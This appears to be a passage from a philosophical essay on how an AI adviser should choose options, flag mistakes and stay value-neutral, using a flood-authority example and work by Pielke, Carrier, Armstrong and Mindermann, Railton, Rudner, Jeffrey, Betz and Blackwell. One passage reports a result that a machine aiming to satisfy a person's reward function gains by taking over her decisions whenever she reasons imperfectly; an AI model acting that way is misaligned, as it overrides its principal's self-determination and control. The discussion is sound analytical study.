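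Karnofsky's tool ranks the plans it displays. An adviser might instead describe the options without ranking them, hoping to avoid value judgments. Roger Pielke's Honest Broker does this, telling a diner about all the relevant restaurants and recommending none. Pielke's four roles affect the list of options differently. The Pure Scientist and the Science Arbiter only provide information, so they leave the list unchanged. The Issue Advocate shortens it to one favoured option or a few, and the Honest Broker tries to lengthen it.

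Pielke considers all four roles useful in the right circumstances. As Roussos reports, he thinks the two informational roles suit decisions where people agree on values and there is little uncertainty. Advocates and brokers are more useful when people disagree about values and the facts are unclear, as in the flood case. Pielke also warns that a supposed Pure Scientist is often a "stealth" advocate, who steers the decision while claiming only to hand over research.

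A broker can easily leave out steakhouses for a vegetarian, but to leave out every restaurant that is expensive or an hour away, the broker has to guess how much money or time the diner would give up for a good meal.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015), in *Cartography of pathways*, propose choosing options that together represent opposing views about what matters. They discuss large environmental assessments, such as those of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research. They want researchers to act as mapmakers and policymakers as navigators. Each route on the map, which they call a pathway, combines a goal with the means of reaching it and the practical consequences. An assessment might describe the world after 1.5, 2 or 3.5 degrees of warming without recommending any of these as the target.

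They include the goals because they think people can't judge a goal properly until they know what achieving it would involve. Their example is a government that wants to keep warming below 2 degrees as cheaply as possible, and uses carbon taxes and subsidies that lead to a lot of bioenergy. Growing crops for fuel could increase emissions by changing how people use land, and could raise food prices. The government would then have to add food security to its goals, and might even reconsider the 2-degree target. This makes Edenhofer and Kowarsch's map more ambitious than Karnofsky's program, in which the utility function is fixed before any action is evaluated.

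Carrier (2021), in *What Does Good Science-Based Advice to Politics Look Like?*, explains how an adviser can use a value without endorsing it, by presupposing it rather than promoting it. An adviser who says "protect the farms" promotes a value, while one who says "if you want to protect the farms, move the animals first" presupposes it. A listener who doesn't care about farms can still agree with the second statement. Advisers can also work towards a goal that policymakers have commissioned.

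A dispute between two economists shows how much this kind of condition can matter. Economists usually apply a discount rate, which makes future costs count for less than present ones. In 2006 and 2007, William Nordhaus used a rate of 6% and concluded that spending money now to protect the climate would not be worthwhile, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4% and concluded that it would. $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $3 today at 6%, and about $249 at 1.4%. According to Carrier, Nordhaus had based his rate on market interest rates, as if it were a matter of fact, but choosing a rate also means choosing how to share a burden between generations. Nordhaus later let users of his model change the rate.

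Carrier wants advisers to prepare several policy packages, each designed around different values. Against a dangerous virus, for example, one package might put public health first, another the economy and another individual liberty. Each package should be feasible, rest on explicit, coherent values and accurate facts, account for side effects, and differ clearly from the others in what it would achieve. He also wants advisers to offer options that conflict with what politicians currently want, and to resist pressure to give a single answer. He expects the public to trust this kind of advice more, because opposing groups will find their own views somewhere in the range, but he cites no test of this.

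The flood authority's adviser could similarly leave open how much weight to give farmland. The table shows each plan's harm at face value and the weights at which that plan would be the best of the three.

| Plan | Harm to village | Average harm to farmland | Best if farmland's weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert at once | 0 | 12 | below about 0.29 |
| Move the animals, then divert | 2 | 5 | between about 0.29 and 1.6 |
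| Leave the river alone | 10 | 0 | above 1.6 |

An adviser that hands over this table doesn't need to care about farmland or know how much the authority does. It can even leave out some plans without taking sides. A plan that did 3 units of harm to the village and 6 to the farmland would be worse for both than moving the animals first, so no one who cared only about the village and the farmland would choose it.

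But a plan that is worse on both counts may be better on a third. Suppose the discarded plan would have saved a wetland that the other diversion plans would damage. An official who cared about wetlands might have preferred it, but wouldn't find it in the table. Adding damage to wetlands to the comparison would help, but somebody has to think of it, and each new consideration tends to increase the number of plans that would be best by someone's priorities. With ten considerations, the officials might have to read about hundreds of plans.

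### Options that advisers rule out

The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown object that advisers can't keep every alternative open. As Roussos explains their argument, there are so many possible policies that scientists inevitably decide which ones are more feasible or attractive, which makes true neutrality practically impossible. He adds that a judgment about feasibility may conceal one about values. For example, an adviser who rejects a new technology as unrealistic may be assuming that the government won't spend enough to develop it.

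Edenhofer and Kowarsch accept that researchers have to narrow down the pathways and may do so in a biased way. They quote the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who called defining the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". To limit the bias, they want policymakers and other affected people to help select a set of pathways that reflects the main political disagreements. This works better for an assessment that takes years than for a flood expected tonight. It also favours people who already have a voice in the debate, and in the flood case nobody has consulted the farmers.

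Havstad and Brown are right that advisers must leave some options out. As with consequences, advisers need not use their own values to decide what to omit, but they can only look elsewhere for values if they notice that they are making a value judgment.

Roussos describes a case in which advisers may not have noticed that their values were shaping which options they put forward. In early 2020 SAGE, the British government's emergency advisory group, discussed restricting international travel and movement within the UK to slow the spread of Covid-19. The minutes of two February meetings record that the group called such measures "draconian", and it set them aside. The UK introduced no Covid-19 policies until mid-March, when it closed schools and soon afterwards began a lockdown.

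The group also predicted that the restrictions would be ineffective because people in the UK would not tolerate them. Evidence could support or refute that prediction, but Roussos doubts that a committee of medical and epidemiological experts was well placed to judge it. Whether a democratic government should restrict people's movements this way is a different kind of question, and he thinks the committee had no authority to settle it.

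Roussos suspects that the scientists never consciously made that value judgment. He thinks they saw how China had responded to the outbreak in Wuhan and felt it was the wrong approach, so the restrictions never seemed feasible to them. He calls this subconscious issue advocacy. A single word in the minutes is weak evidence for this interpretation of their state of mind. The case also doesn't show that the committee's judgment delayed the lockdown, since ministers could see for themselves what China was doing.

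If he is right, though, the case is a problem for Carrier, who thinks scientists can check feasibility without claiming authority over values. A committee that sincerely followed Carrier's advice might still have left out a package of strict restrictions because it seemed unworkable. Making values explicit would not have prevented this, because advisers can't declare a value judgment they have mistaken for a prediction.

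Advisers could reduce the problem by recording the options they reject and separating their reasons for thinking a policy would fail from their reasons for thinking it would be wrong. With such a record, ministers could have asked for evidence about whether people would comply, and decided for themselves whether the restrictions were acceptable. An AI adviser could easily keep this record, but it would include only the plans the AI had considered, and a search through 2 × 10²² possible plans never reaches most of them.

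The officials could also ask the adviser to search again. In the emails, Karnofsky and Tallinn discussed a user who sees a plan, adds a constraint and receives a new plan, much as a driver can tell Google Maps to use a particular road. If the officials asked for a plan that a farmer would accept, the adviser would probably suggest moving the animals first. But they would ask for such a plan only if they had already thought of the farmers.

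## Deciding what counts as a mistake

Even if an adviser mentions every relevant consequence and sensible option, the principal may still choose badly. Whether the adviser then says so depends on what it counts as a mistake. For example, the checker Leong suggests for egregiously bad decisions can't flag any until someone gives it a test for badness.

A choice can go wrong in three ways. A driver may act on a false belief, such as thinking a road is open when the river has covered it. She may choose a poor means to her own goal, such as taking the road out of habit even though she knows it is flooded. Or her goal itself may be bad, so that she arrives where she meant to, but what she does there is cruel or wasn't worth the journey.

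An adviser can detect the traveller's false belief by checking the road. It has to know where she is going to recognise a poor means of getting there, but it can take her goal as given. It can call the goal itself bad only by applying a standard that she does not supply. An adviser that wants to keep its own values out of the conversation might therefore correct people's beliefs and means but not their goals. That policy works only if the adviser can tell which kind of mistake, if any, led to a choice.

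### One refusal, three explanations

Suppose a landowner beside the river can pay 2 for a barrier to protect her pear orchard. Without it, she in fact has a 10% chance of losing the trees, which most growers would count as a loss of 30. Their expected loss would be 3, so they should buy the barrier, but she declines.

She may think the chance is only 5%, which would bring the expected loss down to 1.5. She may know that the chance is 10% but count the loss of the trees as 15, which also gives 1.5. Or she may accept both figures but miscalculate 10% of 30 as 0.3. If she misjudged the chance or miscalculated, she would presumably welcome a correction. But if she cares less about pears than her neighbours do, there is nothing to correct, and an adviser that kept urging her to buy would be promoting the neighbours' values over hers.

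The refusal looks the same whichever explanation is true. If she reasoned correctly, it shows only that the probability she assigned, multiplied by the loss as she saw it, was less than 2.

Watching her make other choices would help. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes a method, proposed by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, for inferring people's beliefs from their choices between gambles for money. It assumes that people prefer more money to less and better odds to worse. The adviser could offer the landowner a ticket that pays 10 if the river destroys the trees. If she thinks the chance is 5%, the ticket is worth 0.5 to her, and if she thinks it is 10%, the ticket is worth 1. But the method assumes that she is more rational about tickets than about barriers, and she may dislike betting on her own misfortune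 or miscalculate the ticket's value too.

Economists who estimate people's motives from data have the same problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that behaviour alone does not determine a person's beliefs, what she values and how much she discounts the future. One common remedy is to assume that her beliefs match the true odds. The landowner must then value the trees at less than 20, so an adviser that relied on this assumption would never correct a false belief about the river. Another remedy is to treat her values as known. That is reasonable for a player serving in a game, who wants to win. In the orchard, the adviser would assume that the landowner cares about pears as much as other growers do, and would correct her for having different tastes.

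Beliefs are also hard to separate from values. She may value the trees at 15 because she thinks they are diseased and will soon die. If they are healthy, her low valuation rests on a factual mistake, which the adviser would miss if it accepted 15 as simply what she wants.

### Planners and rewards

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved a general version of this problem. They asked whether a machine could work out what people want from their behaviour, given that people often reason badly.

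They describe a person with three mathematical objects. Her policy, π, is what she does in every possible situation. Her reward function, R, scores how much she wants each action in each situation. Her planner, p, turns a reward function into a policy, so it contains all her reasoning, including her biases. A planner and a reward function fit the person if together they produce her policy, that is, if p(R) = π. The observer in their model already knows the whole policy, so watching her further can't teach it anything.

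Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is. Here are three such pairs of planner and reward function for the landowner, along with the explanation most people would accept if they knew she had misjudged the odds.

| Planner | What she wants | Why she declines the barrier | Her mistakes |
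|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | To do exactly what she does | Declining is what she wants most | None |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She would decline whatever she wanted | None |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what she does | She always picks what she wants least | Every choice |
| Sensible but misinformed | To keep her trees and her money | She thinks the chance is 5% | This choice |

The fully rational planner is paired with a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the person does and 0 to everything else. Because this planner always takes the highest reward, it reproduces her behaviour exactly. The anti-rational pair negates every reward and has the planner choose the lowest, so the two changes cancel out.

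All four pairs predict her behaviour equally well, but they differ completely on what her mistakes are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an earlier result to show why this matters. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, then whatever it does, its shortfall from the best outcome under some reward function will be at least half the largest possible shortfall.

Several reward functions can lead a perfectly rational person to the same behaviour. This ambiguity is better known but less serious, because an observer can mostly tell the reward functions apart by seeing how she acts in different environments. If the observer also doesn't know how rational she is, this may not help, because assumptions about her planner (how she turns goals into actions) can be chosen to fit whatever she does in the new environment too.

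### Why simplicity does not pick out the true pair

Most of these explanations look contrived, and scientists usually reject contrived theories in favor of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this idea by measuring a pair's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes it.

Any pair that fits the landowner can generate her policy with one short extra instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function". Her policy therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest pair. A program that has her policy can construct each of the three contrived pairs with a few more short instructions, so all three are nearly as simple as the simplest explanation available. Reversing both parts of the true pair also gives a pair of similar complexity, in which she wants the opposite.

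Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though only as a conjecture, that any explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the contrived ones. It has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and more so for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle what counts as irrational, but people from different cultures disagree about that, and individuals sometimes change their minds.

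The conjecture is open to doubt. Even if a person's wants and reasoning are extremely complex, they may still be the shortest description of her behaviour if they actually produce it. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer. How much this matters depends on how much longer they are, because the usual simplicity rule halves a theory's initial probability for every extra binary digit in its program. If reversing the true pair added two digits, an adviser choosing only between the true pair and the reversed one would still give a 20% probability to the landowner wanting the opposite of what she seems to want. If it added twenty, the odds against the reversed pair would be about a million to one. The theorem does not fix the number of extra digits, which depends on the programming language.

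Even so, nobody has shown that the true pair is the simplest. If it isn't, an adviser that relies on simplicity alone would choose the wrong pair.

### What the extra assumptions do

People regularly recognise one another's mistakes and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others probably want and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, which they call normative assumptions. One is that people don't usually want to lose their orchards, which is enough to rule out the anti-rational landowner. Another is that someone who says she has made a mistake probably has.

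Asking the landowner why she declined settles the matter only if the adviser assumes that she is sincere and understands her own motives. In Armstrong and Mindermann's model, her answer is more behaviour, and under the anti-rational planner she would say the opposite of what she wanted the adviser to know. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) makes a similar point about records of a person's life. If two possible worlds would produce the same records but call for different actions, any procedure based only on the records will be wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds. A longer archive of the same kind doesn't help, but reliable statements, interventions or justified restrictions on the possibilities can.

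Other later work has mostly clarified what an observer can infer from particular assumptions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still finding out what works. If an observer assumes only that such a learner eventually does about as well as possible, it can identify her favourite action in each situation but not how she ranks the rest. If it assumes that she chooses better actions more often than worse ones according to a fixed formula, it can estimate her whole reward function, more accurately where it has seen her act more often. That formula is unrealistic, because she would have to know the value of every action to follow it exactly.

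An official might have to choose between two floodgates, one that works 60% of the time and one that works 20%. If she mistakes half of all failures for successes, the gates will seem to her to work 80% and 60% of the time, so she will behave just like an unbiased official whose gates really are that good. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) proves that an observer who sees only actions can't distinguish people with this kind of fixed bias from unbiased people in a different environment. It argues for active intervention instead, which is sometimes possible. Whether passive observation could detect a bias that varies with a person's beliefs remains an open problem.

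Looking inside the decision-maker may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Her hand loses only if he holds both remaining tens, and she calls his bet. She may want his money and be relying on the odds, or she may want to flatter him by losing and be taking his confident manner as a sign that he has the tens. These motives are opposites here, yet both lead her to call, through different calculations. Someone who could read those calculations could tell which motive she had, provided they knew what each step stood for. Nobody yet knows that in enough detail for a human brain.

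None of these assumptions requires an adviser to have good values. A swindler could correctly assume that the landowner doesn't want to lose her trees. The theorem therefore supports the claim that advisers need a standard for good reasoning and plausible wants that behaviour alone can't provide, but it doesn't show that this standard has to reflect the adviser's own ends.

An adviser also has to decide how to respond to mistakes. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that aims only to satisfy a person's reward function gains by taking over her decisions whenever she is not fully rational. They note that their model does not yet account for mental integrity or self-determination. Without a limit of that kind, an adviser would have another reason to steer her each time it classified one of her choices as a mistake.

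### Choices that change with the presentation

Welfare economists, who study how policies affect people's well-being, have argued about the same problem. They traditionally assumed that people's choices reveal what is good for them. But in one experiment, students choosing between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already received the mug wanted $7.12 to give it up. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so their valuations shouldn't have differed so much. The experiment doesn't show which group was mistaken.

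*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a cautious criterion, by which one option is better for a person than another if she never chooses the second when both are available. Suppose one person gave both valuations of the mug. She would always take the mug over $3 and always take $8 over the mug, so an adviser could rank those options. At $5 her choice would depend on how the options were presented, so the criterion would not rank them.

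This criterion never overrules a person's choices, and *Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends it as requiring no unverifiable assumptions about her underlying objectives. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem because it does not separate her wants from her reasoning. But it also identifies few mistakes. If the landowner refuses the barrier however the seller describes it, her refusal is correct by this criterion, even if she has misread the odds.

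According to Infante and colleagues, Bernheim and Rangel suggest disregarding "suspect" choices, which are those made in conditions that impair a person's ability to take in information, process it or carry out what she wants to do. Few people would object to disregarding a choice someone made while confused by small print. But an adviser would also have to decide whether owning a mug impairs or improves people's judgment of its value, which is harder.

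Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein are more willing to correct people. In *Nudge* (2008), they recommend arranging choices so that people end up better off "as judged by themselves". They say people often make decisions they would not have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control. An adviser could adopt this standard and claim to be applying only the principal's values.

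Infante and colleagues object that this standard assumes a perfectly rational self inside each person, with ordinary psychology as a faulty shell around it. Their example is Joe, who picks cream cake when it is at the front of a cafeteria counter and fruit when the fruit is at the front. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but none of his limitations. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he may still be unable to work out how much pleasure is worth how much health. If he can't, he can take whichever is at the front, as Joe does, without making a logical error. So even without his limitations, Joe might still choose according to how the food is arranged.

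They accept that some mistakes are clear. Energy companies sometimes sell exactly the same product under different tariffs, and a customer who picks a more expensive one has almost certainly made an error. The landowner's bad arithmetic is a similar mistake. Their objection applies when the options differ in more than one way that matters to the person, such as in their effects on both health and pleasure.

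*The econ within or the econ above* replies that correcting preferences doesn't require a hidden self. It appeals to structural rationality, which is about whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how she reasons. An adviser could then treat a mistake as a conflict among the advisee's own attitudes. But noticing a conflict doesn't settle which attitude the advisee should revise.

Savage, the statistician who distinguished grand-world from small-world decisions, preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. His own theory of rational choice does not allow both preferences. After redescribing the gambles as numbered lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and said he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues see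 nothing wrong with his doing so, but they see no proof that he reached the only correct answer. Another person might have kept the second preference and given up the first, or given up the theory.

They suggest a more modest procedure for professionals who have to act on inconsistent evidence, such as a doctor whose unconscious patient earlier gave conflicting answers to a survey. The doctor may adjust the answers to make them consistent and reach a decision, without claiming to have discovered what the patient really wanted. An AI adviser could do the same and tell its principal which answers it had adjusted.

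### What a fully informed principal would reject

Another definition of a mistake is whatever the principal would reject if she were fully informed. The philosopher Peter Railton developed a version of this idea in 1986. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while clear fluids would help. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, a version of Lonnie who reasons without error and knows everything about his body and circumstances. For Railton, what is good for Lonnie is what Lonnie-Plus would want him to want.

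Railton's ideal self advises the actual one, which avoids the problem that the two may need different things. A fully informed landowner would not need a leaflet about flood risk, but she would want her uninformed self to read one. She would also know that the chance was 10% and whether the trees were healthy, and she would do the sum correctly. If she would still count the trees at 15, her actual self's refusal was not a mistake. On this account, an AI adviser seems to need only her values and the facts.

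David Sobel argued in 1994 that full information may not be a coherent idea. People can't fully know what some lives are like without living them, and living one life can prevent someone from knowing another. A person raised in a closed religious community knows that life partly through not having known any alternative. Someone who tried it after years in a city would experience something else. If she forgot each life before starting the next, she would later need some way to recover all those memories and compare them, and it isn't clear that her reaction to them would be especially trustworthy.

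Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that full information might change a person too much. To take in so many possible lives, the landowner would need a far better memory and imagination, and perhaps different sensitivities. The person she became might have concerns that she now finds alien, and she could reasonably ask why that person's wishes should decide what is good for her.

Most advice doesn't need an ideal this demanding. The adviser could ask whether the landowner would change her mind if she learned the true odds, the state of the trees and the correct sum, and neither Sobel's objection nor Rosati's has much force against that test. But someone has to choose those facts. The order in which she learns them may matter too, as it might have for Savage, and she may form a preference while answering. Before telling her anything, the adviser can only predict her reaction. It has to decide whether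 a predicted change of mind would come from understanding or from fatigue, fear or flattery, which means judging her reasoning again.

### Questions without an agreed test

The orchard example assumed a 10% chance of losing the trees. Decades of river records could support such a figure, but some decisions involve events with no comparable record. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Clarifying 'wisdom'*, argues that in unfamiliar, irreversible decisions, what counts as a catastrophic mistake can depend on philosophical questions that an AI would need sensible views about beforehand. Nobody has a clear objective way to check answers to these questions, whose subjects he calls "wisdom concepts".

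His list includes what makes beliefs rational, how to allow for possibilities nobody has thought of, which decision theory to use, how to act when unsure about one's own standards, and what separates real philosophical progress from manipulation or drift. He illustrates the problem with a dialogue between two copies of an AI that has mastered every task with objective feedback. They are considering whether to cooperate with distant civilisations they can never contact, based on how those civilisations make decisions. One copy gives a probability of 0.213 that such minds decide as it does. The other asks why it trusts the principles behind that number, and the first answers that they worked in the past. But those same principles determine what counts as having "worked". The copies then plan to idealise their developers' views, but realise they don't know what idealising means. Railton's theory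 tried to define it, and Sobel and Rosati's objections to that theory would apply here too.

DiGiovanni objects to leaving such questions to wiser AIs later, because the first AIs humans consult will shape the views of the AIs that follow. An AI that is good at tasks where people can check the answers, and has no wish to disempower people, may still lack sound attitudes to questions where nobody can check. An AI might also commit itself too early. Suppose it promises to do whatever the wisest version of its present self would want, and defines wisdom in terms of starting probabilities. If it later decides that this is the wrong way to think about evidence, the promise still binds it.

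DiGiovanni's argument gives no reason to doubt everyday advice, and the landowner's adviser can correct her arithmetic without a theory of philosophical progress. He mostly surveys open questions, and doesn't show that a particular wrong answer would lead to disaster. But his argument affects the policy of correcting only beliefs and means, because an adviser needs a standard for rational belief to call a belief false or unreasonable. Records of river levels leave little room for disagreement about that standard. Goldhaber's advisers, who would warn against an intelligence explosion only if it was really dangerous, would have no such records. If an official puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and her adviser puts it at 10%, they may have the same evidence and care equally about the outcome, and still disagree about which of them is mistaken.

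## Whether advisers can supply neutral information only

If it is hard to say what a principal would count as a mistake, an adviser could describe only what is likely to happen and leave every evaluation to the principal. The sociologist Max Weber defended a similar division of labour for social science in 1904. He thought social scientists could tell people which means would achieve their ends, whether they could achieve those ends at all, and what else the means would bring about. They could also help people notice that two of their aims conflicted. But he thought only the person who had to act could decide whether an end was worth its side effects.

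Weber's kind of adviser would serve the flood authority better than one that only answers the question it is asked. Its job includes reporting side effects, so it would say that diverting the river drowns the fields, without calling this a good or bad trade. But any action has endless side effects, and Weber admitted that people's values determine which ones they investigate. He argued that researchers single out a small part of reality because it matters to them, and that what matters changes with their culture. He still thought their answers could be objective, since even someone with no interest in a question has to accept a correct answer to it.

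There are good reasons to want advice limited to neutral information. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) argues that in a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts. Individuals also lose some control over their own lives if moral assumptions pervade the science they rely on. *Inductive risk* (Dressel) adds the worry about wishful thinking, since wanting something to be true is no evidence that it is. Both concerns seem stronger for AI, because one system could advise thousands of officials and slant all their decisions the same way. A neutral adviser would also restore the original appeal of obedience, because its developers wouldn't have to make it good, only accurate and honest, which they can test against events.

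To be neutral, an adviser would have to choose which facts to state, and state them, without making value judgments. Philosophers of science have argued mostly about whether facts can be stated that way.

### How strong the evidence must be

In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), Rudner found the usual arguments against value-free science too weak. One was that scientists need values to choose their problems. Defenders of value-free science could answer that this choice comes before the science starts, so it is not part of scientific method. Rudner wanted to find a value judgment inside the method itself.

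Rudner's argument starts from the claim that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. He compares the hypothesis that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the hypothesis that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. People should demand much more confidence about the drug.

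A short calculation shows how the stakes set the standard. Let *p* be the probability that a batch is safe, *C₁* the cost of accepting a bad batch and *C₂* the cost of rejecting a good one. Accepting has the lower expected cost when (1 − *p*) × *C₁* is less than *p* × *C₂*, which means when

p > C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

If selling a poisonous batch of a drug is 999 times as bad as throwing away a good one, the manufacturer should accept a batch only if it is more than 99.9% likely to be safe. If selling bad buckles is four times as bad as scrapping good ones, an 80% chance that the buckles are good is enough. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on uncertain evidence "inductive risk". Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had required for the claim that the first atomic bomb would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction,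 and whether anyone had put the question to them that way.

An adviser that tells the flood authority "the levee will hold" has made the same kind of decision. It could avoid that decision by giving the authority a probability instead. Jeffrey (1956) gives this answer in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, where he denies that accepting hypotheses is a scientist's job.

Jeffrey's example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor wants to give it to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. Suppose the batch is 98% likely to be clean, and the doctor needs a probability of at least 99.9% but the vet only 90%. If the scientist accepts the hypothesis that the vaccine is clean, she misleads the doctor, and if she rejects it, she misleads the vet. Using the strictest standard for everyone doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine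 that was good enough. If she reports the 98% probability instead, both can make the right decision. The argument applies even more strongly to scientific laws, which people use for so many purposes that nobody could work out the consequences of wrongly accepting one.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 98% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 98%, and that accepting a hypothesis requires a value judgment. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. This seems right for an ideal adviser, whose degree of belief is just a state it is in. It can be in that state without accepting a claim about it, just as a thermometer can register a temperature without accepting a claim about the temperature.

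Jeffrey was much less confident about real advisers. He conceded that his view needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, that such a theory would be hard to use in practice, and that textbooks state the laws of physics without assigning them probabilities. He counted Rudner's objection among the most serious difficulties and thought that together they might be fatal to his positive proposal. But they wouldn't justify returning to the older picture, because no single verdict would suit both the doctor and the vet.

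### Putting uncertainty into words

Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* revived Rudner's conclusion in 2012 by focusing on scientists who advise rather than scientists in general. Her argument doesn't need his assumption that scientists must accept or reject hypotheses. It needs only the assumption that advisers must communicate their results in a form policymakers can use. She also appeals to the difference between private and public decisions. An adviser must choose what to report, even when holding a belief involves no choice.

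Suppose the flood authority's control room accepts warnings in three colours, with amber starting at a 10% chance that the levee fails. The adviser thinks the chance is somewhere between 8% and 14%. It could report green or amber, and either might be wrong. An adviser that minds a missed flood more than a needless evacuation will report amber. An ideal adviser could avoid this choice by conveying everything it believes to an ideal listener, but a limited adviser faces it whenever the available words or categories are less precise than its beliefs.

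Betz would tell the adviser to report the range. He thinks Rudner's argument works only if scientists have to give plain answers, such as "the levee will hold" or "it won't". They can hedge instead, by giving a range, saying that an outcome is possible, or stating what follows from an assumption they don't endorse. They needn't always give probabilities, which they may not have. He cites the guidance that the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, gave its authors in 2010. The guidance distinguished six levels of knowledge, from a process scientists barely understand to a quantity with a known probability distribution, and matched each level with a suitable kind of statement. For example, authors who know only whether something will rise or fall can report the direction without giving a figure.

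The philosopher Heather Douglas objects that a statement of uncertainty can be wrong too. Deciding that it is accurate enough means deciding that a mistake in it wouldn't matter much, which she considers a moral judgment. Betz replies that scientists can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as the fact that coal burns or that Africa is larger than Australia. No policymaker worries about the remaining chance that those are false. In the extreme case, scientists can say that they don't know what a policy would do, and be almost certain that this is true.

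Betz gives a good answer to Rudner's argument about accepting claims, and it works for limited advisers as well as ideal ones. He admits that scientists may lack the resources to identify every uncertainty, but thinks they can still aim for value-free advice as an ideal. His answer is less helpful for an adviser that has to choose what to talk about. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells policymakers that, as far as anyone knows, a policy could have any of several listed consequences, and might have others. A huge number of consequences are possible in that sense. Diverting the river could drown cattle, delay a wedding or change the route of a migrating goose. Hedging makes each entry on the list true, but the adviser still has to choose the entries. Betz asks scientists to make all the "policy-relevant" uncertainties explicit, but the dispute about advisers is over what makes something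 relevant.

Dressel tests the value-free ideal on an imaginary "perfect scientist" who knows all the available evidence, reasons without bias and puts the advancement of science above other aims. She has to make a methodological choice, such as whether to use a new river model. Using it may lead to a true result (*R*) or an error (*E*), while leaving it out may mean missing a true result (*M*) or avoiding an error (*A*). If the letters stand for how good each outcome is, she should use the model when the probability that its results are true exceeds

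t = (A − E) / ((A − E) + (R − M))

This is Rudner's threshold again, but it also counts the benefits of being right. Suppose, for science alone, a true result is worth 10, an error is worth −10 and not using the model is worth 0 either way. The threshold is then 50%. Suppose a true result is also worth 10 for the people in the valley, but an error is worth −90. If she gives science and the valley equal weight, *R* is still 10 but *E* falls to −50, and the threshold rises to 83%.

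Dressel argues that inductive risk doesn't force even the perfect scientist to use moral or political values, because she can always give the valley a weight of zero. But when the two choices are equally good for science, he thinks she should use those values to break the tie, because it would be wrong to toss a coin when she could protect people without harming her research. Such ties may be fairly common, because the evidence often supports only a range of probabilities. If the model has between a 45% and a 55% chance of being right, science alone doesn't settle whether to use it, and she should leave it out for the valley's sake.

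The perfect scientist's priorities are odd for an AI adviser, since the flood authority didn't ask for advice in order to advance hydrology. The value-free ideal that Dressel examines covers only choices within research, such as which data to collect or which hypothesis to accept, and excludes setting the agenda and applying the results. An adviser that decides whether to bring up the farmland is setting an agenda, so it could satisfy the ideal completely and still need values to make that decision.

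### Information that is better for everyone

An adviser can sometimes choose which facts to give without relying on values, because one source of information may be at least as good as another whatever the listener wants. In the early 1950s, the statistician David Blackwell worked out exactly when this happens.

Suppose a gauge shows whether the river has passed its danger mark, and it is right 90% of the time whether the river is high or low. A watchman radios the reading to the control room, but static reverses one message in ten at random. The message is right 82% of the time, because 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Anyone who could see the gauge could produce an equally good message by rolling a ten-sided die and reversing the reading whenever it came up 1. The message is therefore a degraded copy of the reading. In symbols, with *s* for the true state of the river, *a* for the reading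 and *b* for the message,

P(b | s) = Σₐ g(b | a) · P(a | s)

Here *g* is the chance of each message given each reading, and it doesn't depend on the river.

Under Blackwell's theorem, one source is at least as valuable as another to every decision-maker, whatever their goals and starting beliefs, exactly when the other is a degraded copy of it. An official with the gauge can always degrade its reading herself and act on the result, so she never has to do worse than an official with the radio. It is harder to show that if a source is not a degraded copy of another, some possible decision-maker would do better with it than with the other.

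This gives a value-free sense of "more informative", which supports part of the neutral adviser's case. Jeffrey's scientist should report the 98% probability and not just "clean" or "not clean", because anyone who knows the probability can apply a threshold to get the verdict. An adviser that can report only one of them can therefore choose the probability without knowing whether the listener is a doctor or a vet.

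But Blackwell's theorem doesn't rank every pair of sources. Suppose the village and the farmland each have a 50% chance of flooding, independently, and the authority has one crew that can save either place. The adviser can report whether the village is safe or whether the farmland is safe, but not both. Neither report is a degraded copy of the other, because the floods are independent. If losing the village counts as 10, the average loss the crew prevents depends on which report the officials get and how much the farmland counts.

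| Adviser reports | Farmland counts as 8 | Farmland counts as 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 6 |
| Whether the village is safe | 7 | 8 |
| Whether the farmland is safe | 6.5 | 8.5 |

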